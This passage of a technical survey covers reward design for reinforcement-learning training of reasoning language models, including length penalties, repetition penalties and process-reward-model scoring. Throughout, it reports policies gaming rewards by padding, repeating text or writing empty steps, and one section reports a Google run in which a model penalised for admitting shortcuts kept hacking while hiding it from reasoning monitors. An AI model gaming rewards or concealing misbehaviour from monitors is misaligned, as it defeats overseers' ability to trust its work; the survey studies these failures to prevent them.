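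The limit also acts as a length penalty, since an unfinished solution scores below the baseline and becomes less likely. The share of unfinished solutions did level off before it reached 100%. But this pressure begins only when solutions are already hitting the limit, and it is the same for a solution of 15,000 tokens as for one of 2,000.

### The cosine length reward

Yeo and colleagues wanted a reward that varied with length from the start. It had to put right answers above wrong ones, short right answers above long right ones, and long wrong answers above short wrong ones. They chose a cosine curve because it is smooth and easy to adjust. For a solution of *L* tokens, with a limit of *L*<sub>max</sub>, the reward is

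$$R(L)=r_L+\frac{r_0-r_L}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

where *r*<sub>0</sub> is the reward at length zero and *r*<sub>L</sub> the reward the curve approaches at the limit. Right and wrong answers have separate pairs of values. A solution that reaches the limit gets a fixed penalty instead.

For example, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the reward for a right answer might fall from 1 to 0.5 as the solution lengthens, while the reward for a wrong answer rises from −1 to −0.5.

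| Final answer | 4,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | +0.93 | +0.57 |
| Wrong | −0.93 | −0.57 |

The top row discourages wasted text. The bottom row is meant to make the policy keep working when it is unlikely to be right. A long failure takes more compute than a short one, but a longer attempt might find the answer, while a quick guess probably won't.

However, the policy also gains from extra text that doesn't help. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being right, however long it writes. Its average reward is 0.2 × 0.93 − 0.8 × 0.93, or −0.56, at 4,000 tokens and −0.34 at 12,000, so padding the solution raises the average reward by 0.22. If the chance is 90%, the same padding lowers the average reward from 0.74 to 0.46. With these values the break-even point is 50%, so the reward encourages short solutions on problems the policy usually solves and long ones, useful or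 not, on problems it usually fails.

The cosine reward kept length and accuracy steadier during training than the answer reward did, and the Llama model scored higher on the benchmarks. With the cosine reward and a repetition penalty, the Qwen model's average over four benchmarks rose from 47.3% to 49.7%, whereas training from the same starting point with the plain answer reward collapsed. The 2.4-point gain is modest, and it is probably more important that training did not collapse.

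The reward settings strongly affect length. When Yeo and colleagues reversed the reward curve for right answers, so that longer ones earned more, solutions became much longer. Lowering the reward for right answers relative to wrong ones also lengthened solutions. The researchers describe this as a trained aversion to risk, in which the policy needs more confidence before it stops and commits to an answer.

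### Repetition and the n-gram penalty

With enough training, the Llama model learned to exploit the reward by repeating itself to lengthen its solutions to hard questions, while doing less to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The incentive to repeat was strongest when training accuracy was low, as expected from the arithmetic above, and a stronger repetition penalty was then necessary.

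Their penalty applies to repeated n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive tokens). A program moves through the solution and checks whether each run has occurred before. For example, if *n* = 3 and each word counts as a token, then in "so x is 4 so x is 4" the fifth to seventh words repeat "so x is", and the sixth to eighth repeat "x is 4". The program therefore penalizes only the last four words.

Yeo and colleagues found that the penalty worked better on the repeated tokens themselves than as one deduction from the whole solution's reward. A single deduction would also make the sound reasoning before the loop less likely. Even a charge on one token spreads backwards, however, through the returns of the tokens before it. They limited this with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a later reward for each token of distance. Each kind of reward has its own factor:

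$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\sum_m \gamma_m^{\,l}\,r_{m,t+l}-V(s_t)$$

Here *r*<sub>m,t+l</sub> is the reward of type *m* that arrives *l* tokens after token *t*, and *V* is the value model's prediction. With γ = 0.99, a token 100 places before a repetition receives 37% of the penalty, and one 1,000 places before it receives almost none.

The answer reward, by contrast, needs little or no discounting, because it arrives at the end of a solution that may run to thousands of tokens. Even γ = 0.999 would leave a token 5,000 places earlier with less than 1% of the reward. When Yeo and colleagues lowered this factor, the policy switched approaches more often, quickly gave up on those that didn't lead straight to an answer, and became less accurate. They attribute this to too little credit reaching the early steps that make a later answer possible.

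With the repetition penalty in place, the model scored better on the benchmarks and wrote shorter solutions. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses a more lenient version. It computes the repeated share of a solution,

$$\text{repeated share}=1-\frac{\text{distinct n-grams}}{\text{all n-grams}}$$

and charges nothing until this share passes a threshold, after which the penalty grows linearly. Some repetition is normal in mathematics, where a solution may copy the same expression from line to line, so a threshold seems sensible. Penalties of this sort catch only what their designers thought to measure. In other experiments, length penalties on individual steps failed to stop padding, and one policy's repetition escaped the detector.

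### Truncation and cost

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses the damage done by the length limit. It gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and by default a truncated solution also received a penalty. A sound solution that ran slightly over the limit therefore counted as a failure, which gave the policy misleading information about its reasoning. DAPO's soft punishment adds a term that starts before the limit:

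$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & L\le 16{,}384\\[1ex] \dfrac{16{,}384-L}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<L\le 20{,}480\\[2ex] -1 & L>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

A solution of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the punishment zone, loses 0.5, so it scores 0.5 if its answer is right and −1.5 if it is wrong. The score still drops by 2 at the limit, from about 0 for a right answer just below it to −2 for a solution that overruns without an answer. But the penalty now increases gradually over the 4,096 tokens before the limit. Solutions below 16,384 tokens have no length penalty, and a wrong solution never scores higher for being longer.

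DAPO trained Qwen2.5-32B, adding its changes one at a time and measuring accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts at each problem. Leaving truncated solutions out of the update raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. After another change raised it to 38%, the soft punishment raised it to 41%. Making many attempts per problem reduces the noise in measuring one trained model, but another training run might have given a different result, and the soft punishment's three-point gain might differ if the changes were added in another order. The six-point gain from leaving out truncated solutions is clearer evidence that mislabelling solutions as failures was harming training.

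GRPO also creates an unintended length incentive outside the reward, because it averages over the tokens in each rollout before it averages over rollouts. A wrong rollout with an advantage of −0.775 pushes down each of its tokens by 0.000775 if it has 1,000 of them, and by a tenth of that if it has 10,000. Long failures therefore get a weaker correction per token, as they do by design under the cosine reward. *DAPO* reports that this let gibberish and repetition persist in long solutions. It instead averages over all the tokens in the group at once, which added one more point of accuracy and made the growth in length steadier.

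The Chinese company Moonshot AI had a different concern, the cost of generating long solutions. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compare each solution's length with the shortest and longest in its group:

$$\lambda=0.5-\frac{L-L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}}-L_{\text{shortest}}}$$

The length reward uses a value λ, which is +0.5 for the shortest solution in a group and −0.5 for the longest. A right answer receives λ, and a wrong answer receives λ or 0, whichever is lower. If the group ranges from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the 2,000-token solution gets +0.5 when right and 0 when wrong, while the 10,000-token solution gets −0.5 either way. A designer can weight this length reward and add it to the answer reward.

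Because the formula uses the group's own range, it sets no length that counts as short enough. If the lengths run only from 2,000 to 2,010 tokens, the shortest and longest solutions still get +0.5 and −0.5. When every answer in the group is right, the answer reward cancels out and the policy learns only to be shorter. Du and colleagues found that the penalty slowed early training, so they added it only later.

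Under Kimi's rule, shortening a wrong answer raises its reward only until it reaches the midpoint of the group's length range, but that midpoint falls as the group's solutions get shorter. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that pushing wrong answers to be shorter invites reward hacking, because a policy can raise its score by writing less without solving more problems. It favors rewarding brevity only in right answers, which it says keeps accuracy higher than Kimi's rule does.

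| Rule | Problem it addresses | Long wrong answers | Effect on training or accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yeo and colleagues | Runs that stall as solutions outgrow the limit | Penalised less | Steadier training, better benchmark scores |
| *DAPO* | Sound solutions cut off at the limit | Penalised more near the limit | 38% to 41% on AIME 2024 |
| Du and colleagues | The cost of long solutions | Penalised above the group's midpoint | Slower early training |

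### When penalties are added together

*Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, a bachelor's thesis by Pradipta at the University of Groningen, found that the simplest of three rewards worked best. Pradipta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 1,000 GSM8K problems, with five runs for each reward. Rewarding only the answer and format gave 48.4% on the test set. Adding a cosine length term and a repetition term lowered this to 22.8%, and three of those five runs collapsed. A third mixture, which also rewarded phrases such as "Step 1", reached 29.9%.

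The thesis concludes that simpler rewards are better, but its formulas suggest a narrower explanation, which is that this particular reward encouraged length. Its cosine term rises with length for both right answers, from 0.8 to 1.8, and wrong ones, from −0.9 to −0.1. Yeo and colleagues had seen length increase sharply under that setting. The repetition term was also too weak to stop a model from gaining reward by padding its answers with repeated text. After weighting, growing from zero tokens to the 500-token cap could add 0.08 to a wrong solution's reward and 0.10 to a right one's, while the penalty for even total repetition was at most 0.05. Average length rose from 287 tokens under the simple reward to 412 under the second, and the thesis describes verbose answers with little content.

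Giving a reward term a small weight also does not reliably limit its effect under GRPO. When all six rollouts in a group are wrong, small differences in length can dominate the update, as small differences in language could with DeepSeek's reward. The learning rate was 50 times DAPO's, which may have made collapse more likely, though the simple reward was steady in all five runs. The mixture with the most terms also beat the one with fewer. Five runs per reward is a strength, and more than in many larger studies, but the runs test a faulty mixture on one small model and cannot show whether a sound one would help.

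Larger studies do find problems, even with a single length penalty added to the answer reward. Wang and colleagues report that such penalties under GRPO tend to shorten solutions until accuracy suddenly collapses, often early in training. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) identifies two causes in the common rule that subtracts a small penalty per token from right answers and gives wrong answers 0. The first is that wrong answers, which have no length penalty, distort the group average used as the baseline. If two of eight answers are right and those two average 8,000 tokens, the group's average penalty is equivalent to only 2,000 tokens, so a right answer of 8,000 tokens is treated as 6,000 tokens too long. The second is that hard problems need longer solutions, so a fixed penalty per token takes the most reward from right answers to the problems the model solves least often.

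Several remedies make the length penalty depend on difficulty. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one that estimates difficulty from the policy's success rate across several rollouts and penalises length more on easy problems. GRPO-λ, described in the survey by Wang and colleagues, applies a length penalty only to the groups with the highest share of right answers and gives the others an ordinary reward. Like Moonshot's delayed penalty, both methods let the policy learn to solve a problem before it learns to solve it briefly.

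Adding rewards together before normalising them creates a further problem, which *GDPO* (2026) examines. Suppose a group has two rollouts, and each can earn 1 point for a right answer and 1 for staying within a length limit. If one rollout earns both points and the other neither, the totals are 2 and 0. If they differ only on length, the totals might be 1 and 0. GRPO converts both pairs to advantages of +1 and −1, so it reinforces a right and brief answer no more strongly than one that is only brief. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives advantages of ±2 in the first case and ±1 in the second. On a mathematics task where GRPO's training collapsed, GDPO's accuracy on the training problems kept improving.

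This is better evidence than the thesis for the importance of how rewards are combined, because the same rewards failed under one rule and worked under the other. The rule that worked doesn't remove every conflict. Normalising a finely graded length reward separately can make a difference of a few tokens count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, unless the designer gives the length reward a low weight afterwards.

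Another option is to multiply the answer reward by the penalties. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a small model trained this way with format and repetition penalties, and with a length penalty only on right answers. If a wrong answer scores 0, good formatting cannot raise its reward. But the policy then learns nothing about repetition from wrong answers, where Yeo and colleagues found most of it.

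Mixed rewards can also work well. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues combined format, answer and PRM rewards in the ratio 1:4:3 and slightly reduced the reward for solutions with many steps. Starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, they raised accuracy from 84.6% to 88.0% on MATH-500 and from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, where the average solution shrank from 11,815 tokens to 2,779. Three models trained from the same starting model with a cosine reward scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, and their solutions stayed above 10,000 tokens. That cosine reward had the opposite slope for wrong answers, from −0.5 when short to −1 when long, so two rewards called "cosine" may push the length of failed solutions in opposite directions. The models compared also differed in training data and settings, and eight points on AIME is between two and three problems.

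Even without an answer reward, the exact choice of ideal length can matter fairly little if the length term penalises both very short and very long solutions. Xin and colleagues varied the ideal length in their format-and-length reward from 40% to 80% of the maximum, and average accuracy stayed between 55.4% and 57.4%. When they removed the penalty for long solutions, solutions grew to the maximum length. When they set the ideal at 10%, solutions shrank throughout training and exploration worsened.

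### Penalising what the reasoning admits

A program can measure length directly, but a penalty for cheating has to rely on signs of cheating. One of the clearest is a model's statement in its reasoning that it is taking a shortcut. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model could avoid such a penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it.

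The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), and concern a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over that run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

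If those features track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start correspond to 126 at the end. On that assumption, unadmitted hacks rise from about 11 to 46, while admitted ones fall only from 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for hacking terms would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the original run. It is unclear from the passage Cheng quotes whether the tasks were mathematical, so the percentages may not carry over to training on mathematics. But the incentive to hide hacking would exist wherever a policy can exploit an answer checker and a grader penalises it for admitting this.

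Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The repetition penalty and DeepSeek's language term also act on that text, but their purpose is to change the text itself, by stopping the policy from repeating itself or mixing languages. An admission of cheating is useful as evidence of the cheating, and a policy penalised for it can stop admitting to cheating but continue to cheat.

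## Clipping and differencing the scores of a process reward model

The cosine length reward gave the policy a mild incentive to pad its solutions to hard problems. Adding up the scores of a process reward model creates a much stronger incentive to pad. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed how quickly this can ruin a training run and proposed two small changes to the scores that prevent it.

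They wanted to know whether reward models that are good at choosing among finished solutions also help during training, when the program can already check the answer. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on questions from a public collection called MathInstruct, and built an ORM and a PRM from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained the PRM on *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels, using eight endings per step from a 7-billion-parameter completer. During reinforcement learning, a right answer earned 5 points and each step earned its PRM score, which lies between 0 and 1:

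$$R=5\,r_{\text{answer}}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

### Why the sum has no ceiling

Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, ..., the trained policy began its solution with five steps that read, in full, "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". The PRM scored them 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. Later steps consisted of an emoji or a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The return for the whole output was 146.42. Each step can score at most 1 and a correct answer adds 5, so the output must have had at least 142 steps.

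The first five steps contain no mathematics, but together they earn 4.78 points, almost as much as a right answer. The PRM probably scored them highly because they contain no mistakes. An empty step barely changes the completer's chance of solving the problem, so if the completer could solve it before the step, at least one of its eight endings will probably still succeed and the step will be labelled correct.

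The one-word steps scored badly, but even a bad score is positive. Suppose the policy has finished its solution and can either stop or write "Step ready". Stopping earns nothing more, while the extra step earns 0.12. Each further step also earns more reward than stopping, so only the maximum solution length limits the sum. The padding appeared even though Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, a hundred times R1-Zero's.

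After one epoch (a pass through the training questions), the policy's accuracy on the MATH test set had fallen from 24.90% to 11.16%, and it got worse after that. This is hard to reconcile with *Math-Shepherd*, where PPO with a PRM labelled in the same way improved a policy. The two studies used different models and settings, and it is unclear which difference mattered.

Gao and colleagues also tried normalising the step scores as *DeepSeekMath* does. This delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Accuracy was 29.66% after the second epoch, began to drop sharply in the third, and reached 12.36% after the fifth. A run stopped after two epochs would therefore have made normalisation look successful. Subtracting the average penalises below-average steps, but a policy can still increase its reward by adding steps that score above the average, as "Find known numbers" probably would.

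### Clip

The first remedy, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and then replaces anything above zero with zero:

$$c_k=\min(s_k-\eta,\;0)$$

If η is 0.7, steps that score 0.98 and 0.75 both get 0, and a step that scores 0.12 gets −0.58. Gao and colleagues intend η to be low enough that most steps get 0, so that the PRM affects training only when it gives a step a low score.

Under Clip, an extra step can never raise the return. If the policy adds 100 steps scoring 0.12 to a solution, the raw sum rises by 12, but the clipped sum falls by 58. However, adding 100 empty steps scoring 0.98 leaves the clipped sum unchanged, so Clip neither rewards nor punishes this sort of padding. A solution with very few steps, or none, also gets the maximum of 0 from this term, so only the answer reward encourages the policy to attempt the problem.

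Clip still adds up the scores of later steps, so a correct step gets less credit when a later step is wrong, a problem that Delta avoids.

### Delta

Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next step's score. The last step gets nothing from the PRM, because the answer reward already covers it, and the step before it gets its full score:

$$d_k=\begin{cases}s_k-s_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ s_k & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K\end{cases}$$

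This looks backwards, since a step earns more if the next one is worse. But the training program credits a step with its return, which includes all the later payments. In that sum, every score except the first appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign:

$$(s_k-s_{k+1})+(s_{k+1}-s_{k+2})+\dots+(s_{K-2}-s_{K-1})+s_{K-1}=s_k$$

Everything after *s*<sub>k</sub> cancels. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. With the answer reward included, the return from any step before the last is

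$$R_k=s_k+5\,r_{\text{answer}}$$

and the return from the last step is the answer reward alone. Each step is therefore judged by its own score and by whether the solution ends correctly. For the whole solution, the PRM contributes only the score of the first step, which is at most 1 however many steps follow.

The table applies each rule to the four step scores used earlier (0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2), with η = 0.7 and no answer reward.

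| Step | PRM score | Return, raw scores | Return, Clip | Return, Delta | Return, Clip then Delta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With Clip alone, the first two steps receive the same penalty as the faulty third step. Applying Delta after Clip puts the whole penalty on the third step. The fourth step receives no penalty because Delta does not use the last step's score.

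Clipping first also fixes a flaw in Delta. Under Delta alone, a step before the last receives its own positive score, while the last step receives none. The policy can therefore still gain more from adding a filler step than from finishing, as long as it eventually gives the right answer. Clipped scores are never above zero, so the policy gains nothing by delaying. The run with Delta alone didn't collapse, so this flaw may not matter much when a right answer is worth five times the highest possible step score.

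Delta resembles an older technique called potential-based shaping, which *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) applies to its own reward model. The designer assigns every partial solution a value called its potential, and rewards each step with the potential after it minus the potential before it. These rewards also telescope. Any policy that is best under the shaped reward is provably also best under the original one, so shaping can speed up learning without changing its goal.

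Delta subtracts in the opposite direction and has no such guarantee. Each step's return includes that step's own score, so training can favor a step that the PRM overrates even if that step makes the right answer less likely. If a right answer is worth 5 points, an extra 0.5 from the PRM outweighs a drop of less than ten percentage points in the chance of being right. Delta limits how much the policy can gain by exploiting the PRM but doesn't eliminate the gain.

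### Length penalties and averages

Gao and colleagues tested two simple, common fixes for padding. They took a finished solution to a problem about baseball cards and made three padded versions, which added empty steps such as "Step done" to the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the final line with the answer. A sound reward should not score any of these versions above the original.

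The raw PRM scores strongly favoured solutions padded with empty steps or a repeated middle step. So did a length penalty, which subtracts an amount from each step's score, because a filler step still raises the total whenever its score exceeds that amount. Length normalisation divides the total score by the number of steps, so repeating a line that scores above the average raises the result. With enough repetitions of the final line, both methods scored the padded solution higher than the original. Clip and Delta kept the returns bounded when the padding was empty steps or a repeated middle step, and Clip scored solutions lower as the padding grew.

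*PRPO* (2026) describes adding the average PRM score to the answer reward as common practice. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward of this kind on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It gave a weight of 0.4 to the share of steps that the PRM marked correct and 0.6 to the PRM's verdict on the whole solution. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps, which raises the share because one wrong step leaves 75% correct in a four-step solution but 95% in a twenty-step one. When a different formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put its entire solution into a single step, which earned the full reward. Averaging limits the maximum score, as Gao and colleagues wanted, but a policy can still raise its score by changing how it divides the text.

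### Results on MATH

The next table gives the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH test set. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, while in sampling it draws tokens at random, as it does during training.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Answer and ORM | 30.57 | 27.12 |
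| Answer and raw PRM scores (epoch 1) | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Answer and normalised PRM scores (epoch 2) | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Answer and normalised PRM scores (epoch 5) | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Answer and PRM with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Answer and PRM with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Answer and PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Training with raw PRM scores lowers the policy's score by 19 points compared with the answer reward alone, and Clip and Delta each prevent that loss. It is much less certain that the PRM then adds anything to the answer reward. The best greedy score is 0.86 points above the answer reward's, which is 43 of the 5,000 test problems. At this level of accuracy, the standard error of one score is about 0.65 points, and that of the difference between two independent scores is about 0.92. Both policies were tested on the same problems, so the standard error of the difference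 is somewhat smaller here, but a gain of 0.86 could still easily be chance. Gao and colleagues also do not report how much the result varies between training runs.

They repeated the comparison on five more models. Each pair of numbers below gives accuracy on MATH with the answer reward alone, then with the PRM added through Clip and Delta.

| Model | Greedy, before training | Greedy, after training | Sampled, before training | Sampled, after training |
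| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.90 | 30.58 / 31.44 | 16.79 | 27.05 / 28.20 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 69.98 | 70.26 / 70.94 | 64.51 | 66.29 / 68.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.00 | 76.34 / 76.78 | 72.05 | 74.22 / 74.63 |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.54 | 60.14 / 60.54 | 48.27 | 56.39 / 58.17 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 75.30 | 76.42 / 76.00 | 72.09 | 73.12 / 74.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.30 | 83.16 / 83.38 | 52.76 | 79.95 / 81.22 |

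In greedy decoding, the PRM adds 0.4 points on average and makes one model worse. The sampled scores are better evidence of a benefit. All six improve, by 1.2 points on average, and if the PRM had no effect, all six would improve by chance only one time in 64. The PRM therefore probably helps, but only a little. It seems to make models more reliable on problems they could already solve, because the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts changed by less than half a point in every comparison, and fell slightly for Qwen2-7B.

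The PRM contributed little to the largest gain in the study, a 28-point rise in the sampled accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The answer reward alone produced 27 of those points. Before training, this model tended to write strange characters when sampled, and reinforcement learning seems mostly to have corrected this. On GSM8K, its sampled accuracy was 95.07% with or without the PRM.

### Whether an ORM can add anything

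Adding the ORM changed greedy accuracy by 0.01 points, and the length of solutions and number of steps also developed much as they did under the answer reward alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that an ORM adds nothing when the program can check the answer, because it only predicts the result of that check. Perfect predictions would just increase the reward for right answers, and any wrong predictions add noise.

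*Hybrid Reinforcement* reaches a different conclusion about the same kind of reward model, though its results partly agree. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scores whole solutions. Training with the answer check alone gave an average score of 58.3% on four benchmarks. Weighted sums of the check and the reward model gave 55.9% to 58.7%, depending on the weights, so simple addition again gave almost no improvement.

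But when the program used the reward model only to rank solutions that had received the same verdict from the check, the average rose to 62.0%. Rejected solutions get between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, depending on where the reward model's score falls between the lowest and the highest in their set, so a rejected solution always gets less than an accepted one. About a third of the gain came from a separate change, which gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. With a Llama-based model, the same method raised the average from 37.6% to 40.1%.

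One likely reason for the difference is the training algorithm. GRPO gets no training signal from eight wrong answers with equal scores, so even a rough ranking of them adds information, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small differences in reward. Under PPO, which Gao and colleagues used, eight wrong answers still produce negative advantages if the value model predicted some success, so the ORM adds less. Their finding therefore holds for an ORM added to an exact check under PPO, but not for every way of combining the two.

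In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, ranking the rejected solutions helped more than ranking the accepted ones. Some of that benefit may come from the check's mistakes. If the check rejects a right answer because of its format, the reward model can still rank that solution above the wrong ones.

### Later evidence on raw and bounded scores

Training on summed scores also collapsed with a larger PRM trained on human labels. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the human labels of PRM800K and used its summed scores to train Qwen2.5-Math models. Training collapsed at step 25, even when one problem in ten also had an answer reward. By step 80, the average over five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training.

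The PRM gave faulty steps negative scores, so the failure does not require every step to have a positive score. Steps that planned a solution scored much higher than steps that carried it out, and the policy learned to plan without solving the problem. Replacing the sum of the step scores with their minimum delayed this kind of failure considerably.

*Linking Process to Outcome* saw the padding itself again. When it trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the scores of an ordinary PRM, the reward rose quickly while the solutions became long and extremely repetitive and accuracy fell. Its own reward model avoids this in much the same way as Clip. The model estimates *h*, the probability that a solution goes wrong at a given step if it was sound until then, and the step's reward is

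$$r_k=\log(1-h_k)$$

This reward is 0 for a step that is certainly sound and negative for any other, so an extra step can never raise the total. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is right. Without any answer reward, the policy trained with this PRM scored 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM and 76.2% for the answer reward alone. Combining this PRM with the answer reward raised the score to 80.4%.

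Capping the reward is not enough if the reward itself is wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems with PRM scores as the only reward. The reward was the last step's score with one PRM and the lowest score in the solution with another, rather than a sum of scores, so it could not exceed 1 in either case.

With the first, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. With the second, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This sentence contains no error, so its lowest score is perfect. These problems are far too hard for such a small model, which would rarely have earned an answer reward. Still, the result suggests that Clip and Delta worked partly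 because of the 5 points for a right answer, which a policy can't earn by writing only that sentence.

Bounded PRM scores have not reliably beaten the answer reward since then either. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) gives each step only its own PRM score, which is the return that Delta produces for every step but the last. Following *VeriGate*, it uses these scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, and otherwise trains on the answer reward alone. Of the PRMs it tested over six benchmarks, only its own clearly improved on GRPO with the answer reward. That PRM averaged 2.1 points more than a widely used PRM from the Qwen family, which averaged 63.3%.

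## Process advantage verifiers: rewarding progress toward the answer

A PRM trained on sampled continuations scores how promising the solution is after each step, so a step that contributes nothing can still score highly if the earlier steps were good or the problem is easy. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that the reward for a step should instead be the change it makes in the chance of reaching the right answer. They measure that chance with a second model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from the point the policy has reached. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a network trained to predict these changes.

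### Position and progress

Let *Q*<sup>π</sup> be the policy's chance of reaching the right answer after it takes a step, and *V*<sup>π</sup> its chance just before. The step's progress, or advantage, is *A*<sup>π</sup> = *Q*<sup>π</sup> − *V*<sup>π</sup>. In the conference version of the paper, Setlur and colleagues (2025) give an example with two partial solutions and three possible next steps for each.

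| Partial solution | Chance before the step | Chance after each step | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.70 | −0.05, −0.10, +0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 | +0.20, +0.05, −0.05 |

Suppose a program can keep only two of the six continuations. If it ranks them by chance of success, it keeps those at 0.70 and 0.55. But the step that led to 0.55 made success less likely, and the program drops the most helpful step, which raised the chance from 0.30 to 0.50. If it ranks them by chance of success plus progress, with any weight above 0.2 on progress, it keeps the helpful step in place of the one that led to 0.55.

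For training, Setlur and colleagues combine the policy's chance of success with the prover's progress, in what they call the effective reward:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),\qquad A^{\mu}(s,a)=Q^{\mu}(s,a)-V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here *s* is the problem together with the steps written so far, *a* is the next step, μ is the prover and α is a weight. The answer reward can supply the first term because its average over all rollouts that continue from a step is *Q*<sup>π</sup>.

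Consider the equations 4*x* + 3*y* = 25 and 7*x* + 6*y* = 49. A good step is to subtract the second from twice the first, which gives *x* = 1. A bad step is to conclude that 10*x* + 9*y* = 25. Suppose a weak policy has a 10% chance of solving the problem, which becomes 16% after the good step and 8% after the bad one. A somewhat stronger prover's chance rises from 34% to 50% after the good step and falls to 28% after the bad one. With α = 5, the effective reward is 0.16 + 5 × 0.158 = 0.95 for the good step and 0.08 − 5 × 0.060 = −0.22 for the bad one. The steps differ by 1.17 in effective reward, compared with only 0.08 in the policy's own chance of success.

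### Choosing a prover

The policy isn't useful as its own prover. If μ is π, the effective reward becomes *V*<sup>π</sup> + (1 + α)*A*<sup>π</sup>. The *V*<sup>π</sup> term is the same for every possible next step, so it has no effect, because the probabilities of those steps must add up to 1 and can't all rise together. The remaining term is the advantage that the answer reward already provides, multiplied by 1 + α, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

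This holds only on average, because an answer reward from a single rollout is a noisy estimate of a step's advantage. Sampling more continuations gives a better estimate, and VinePPO samples them from the policy itself. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found that VinePPO needed fewer iterations than a variant of GRPO on an easy graph puzzle, though each iteration took about five times as long.

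A prover that always succeeds is no use either. Its chance is 1 before and after every step, so every step makes zero progress. A prover that always fails gives zero for the same reason. Setlur and colleagues therefore look for provers of middling ability, and suggest letting the policy make *K* attempts and counting a success if any of them is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability *Q*<sup>π</sup>, this best-of-*K* prover succeeds with probability

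$$Q^{\mu}=1-(1-Q^{\pi})^K$$

The table applies the formula to the two equations.

| Attempts (*K*) | Chance before | After good step | After bad step | Progress, good step | Progress, bad step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the policy itself) | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.080 | +0.060 | −0.020 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.502 | 0.284 | +0.158 | −0.060 |
| 32 | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.931 | +0.031 | −0.035 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

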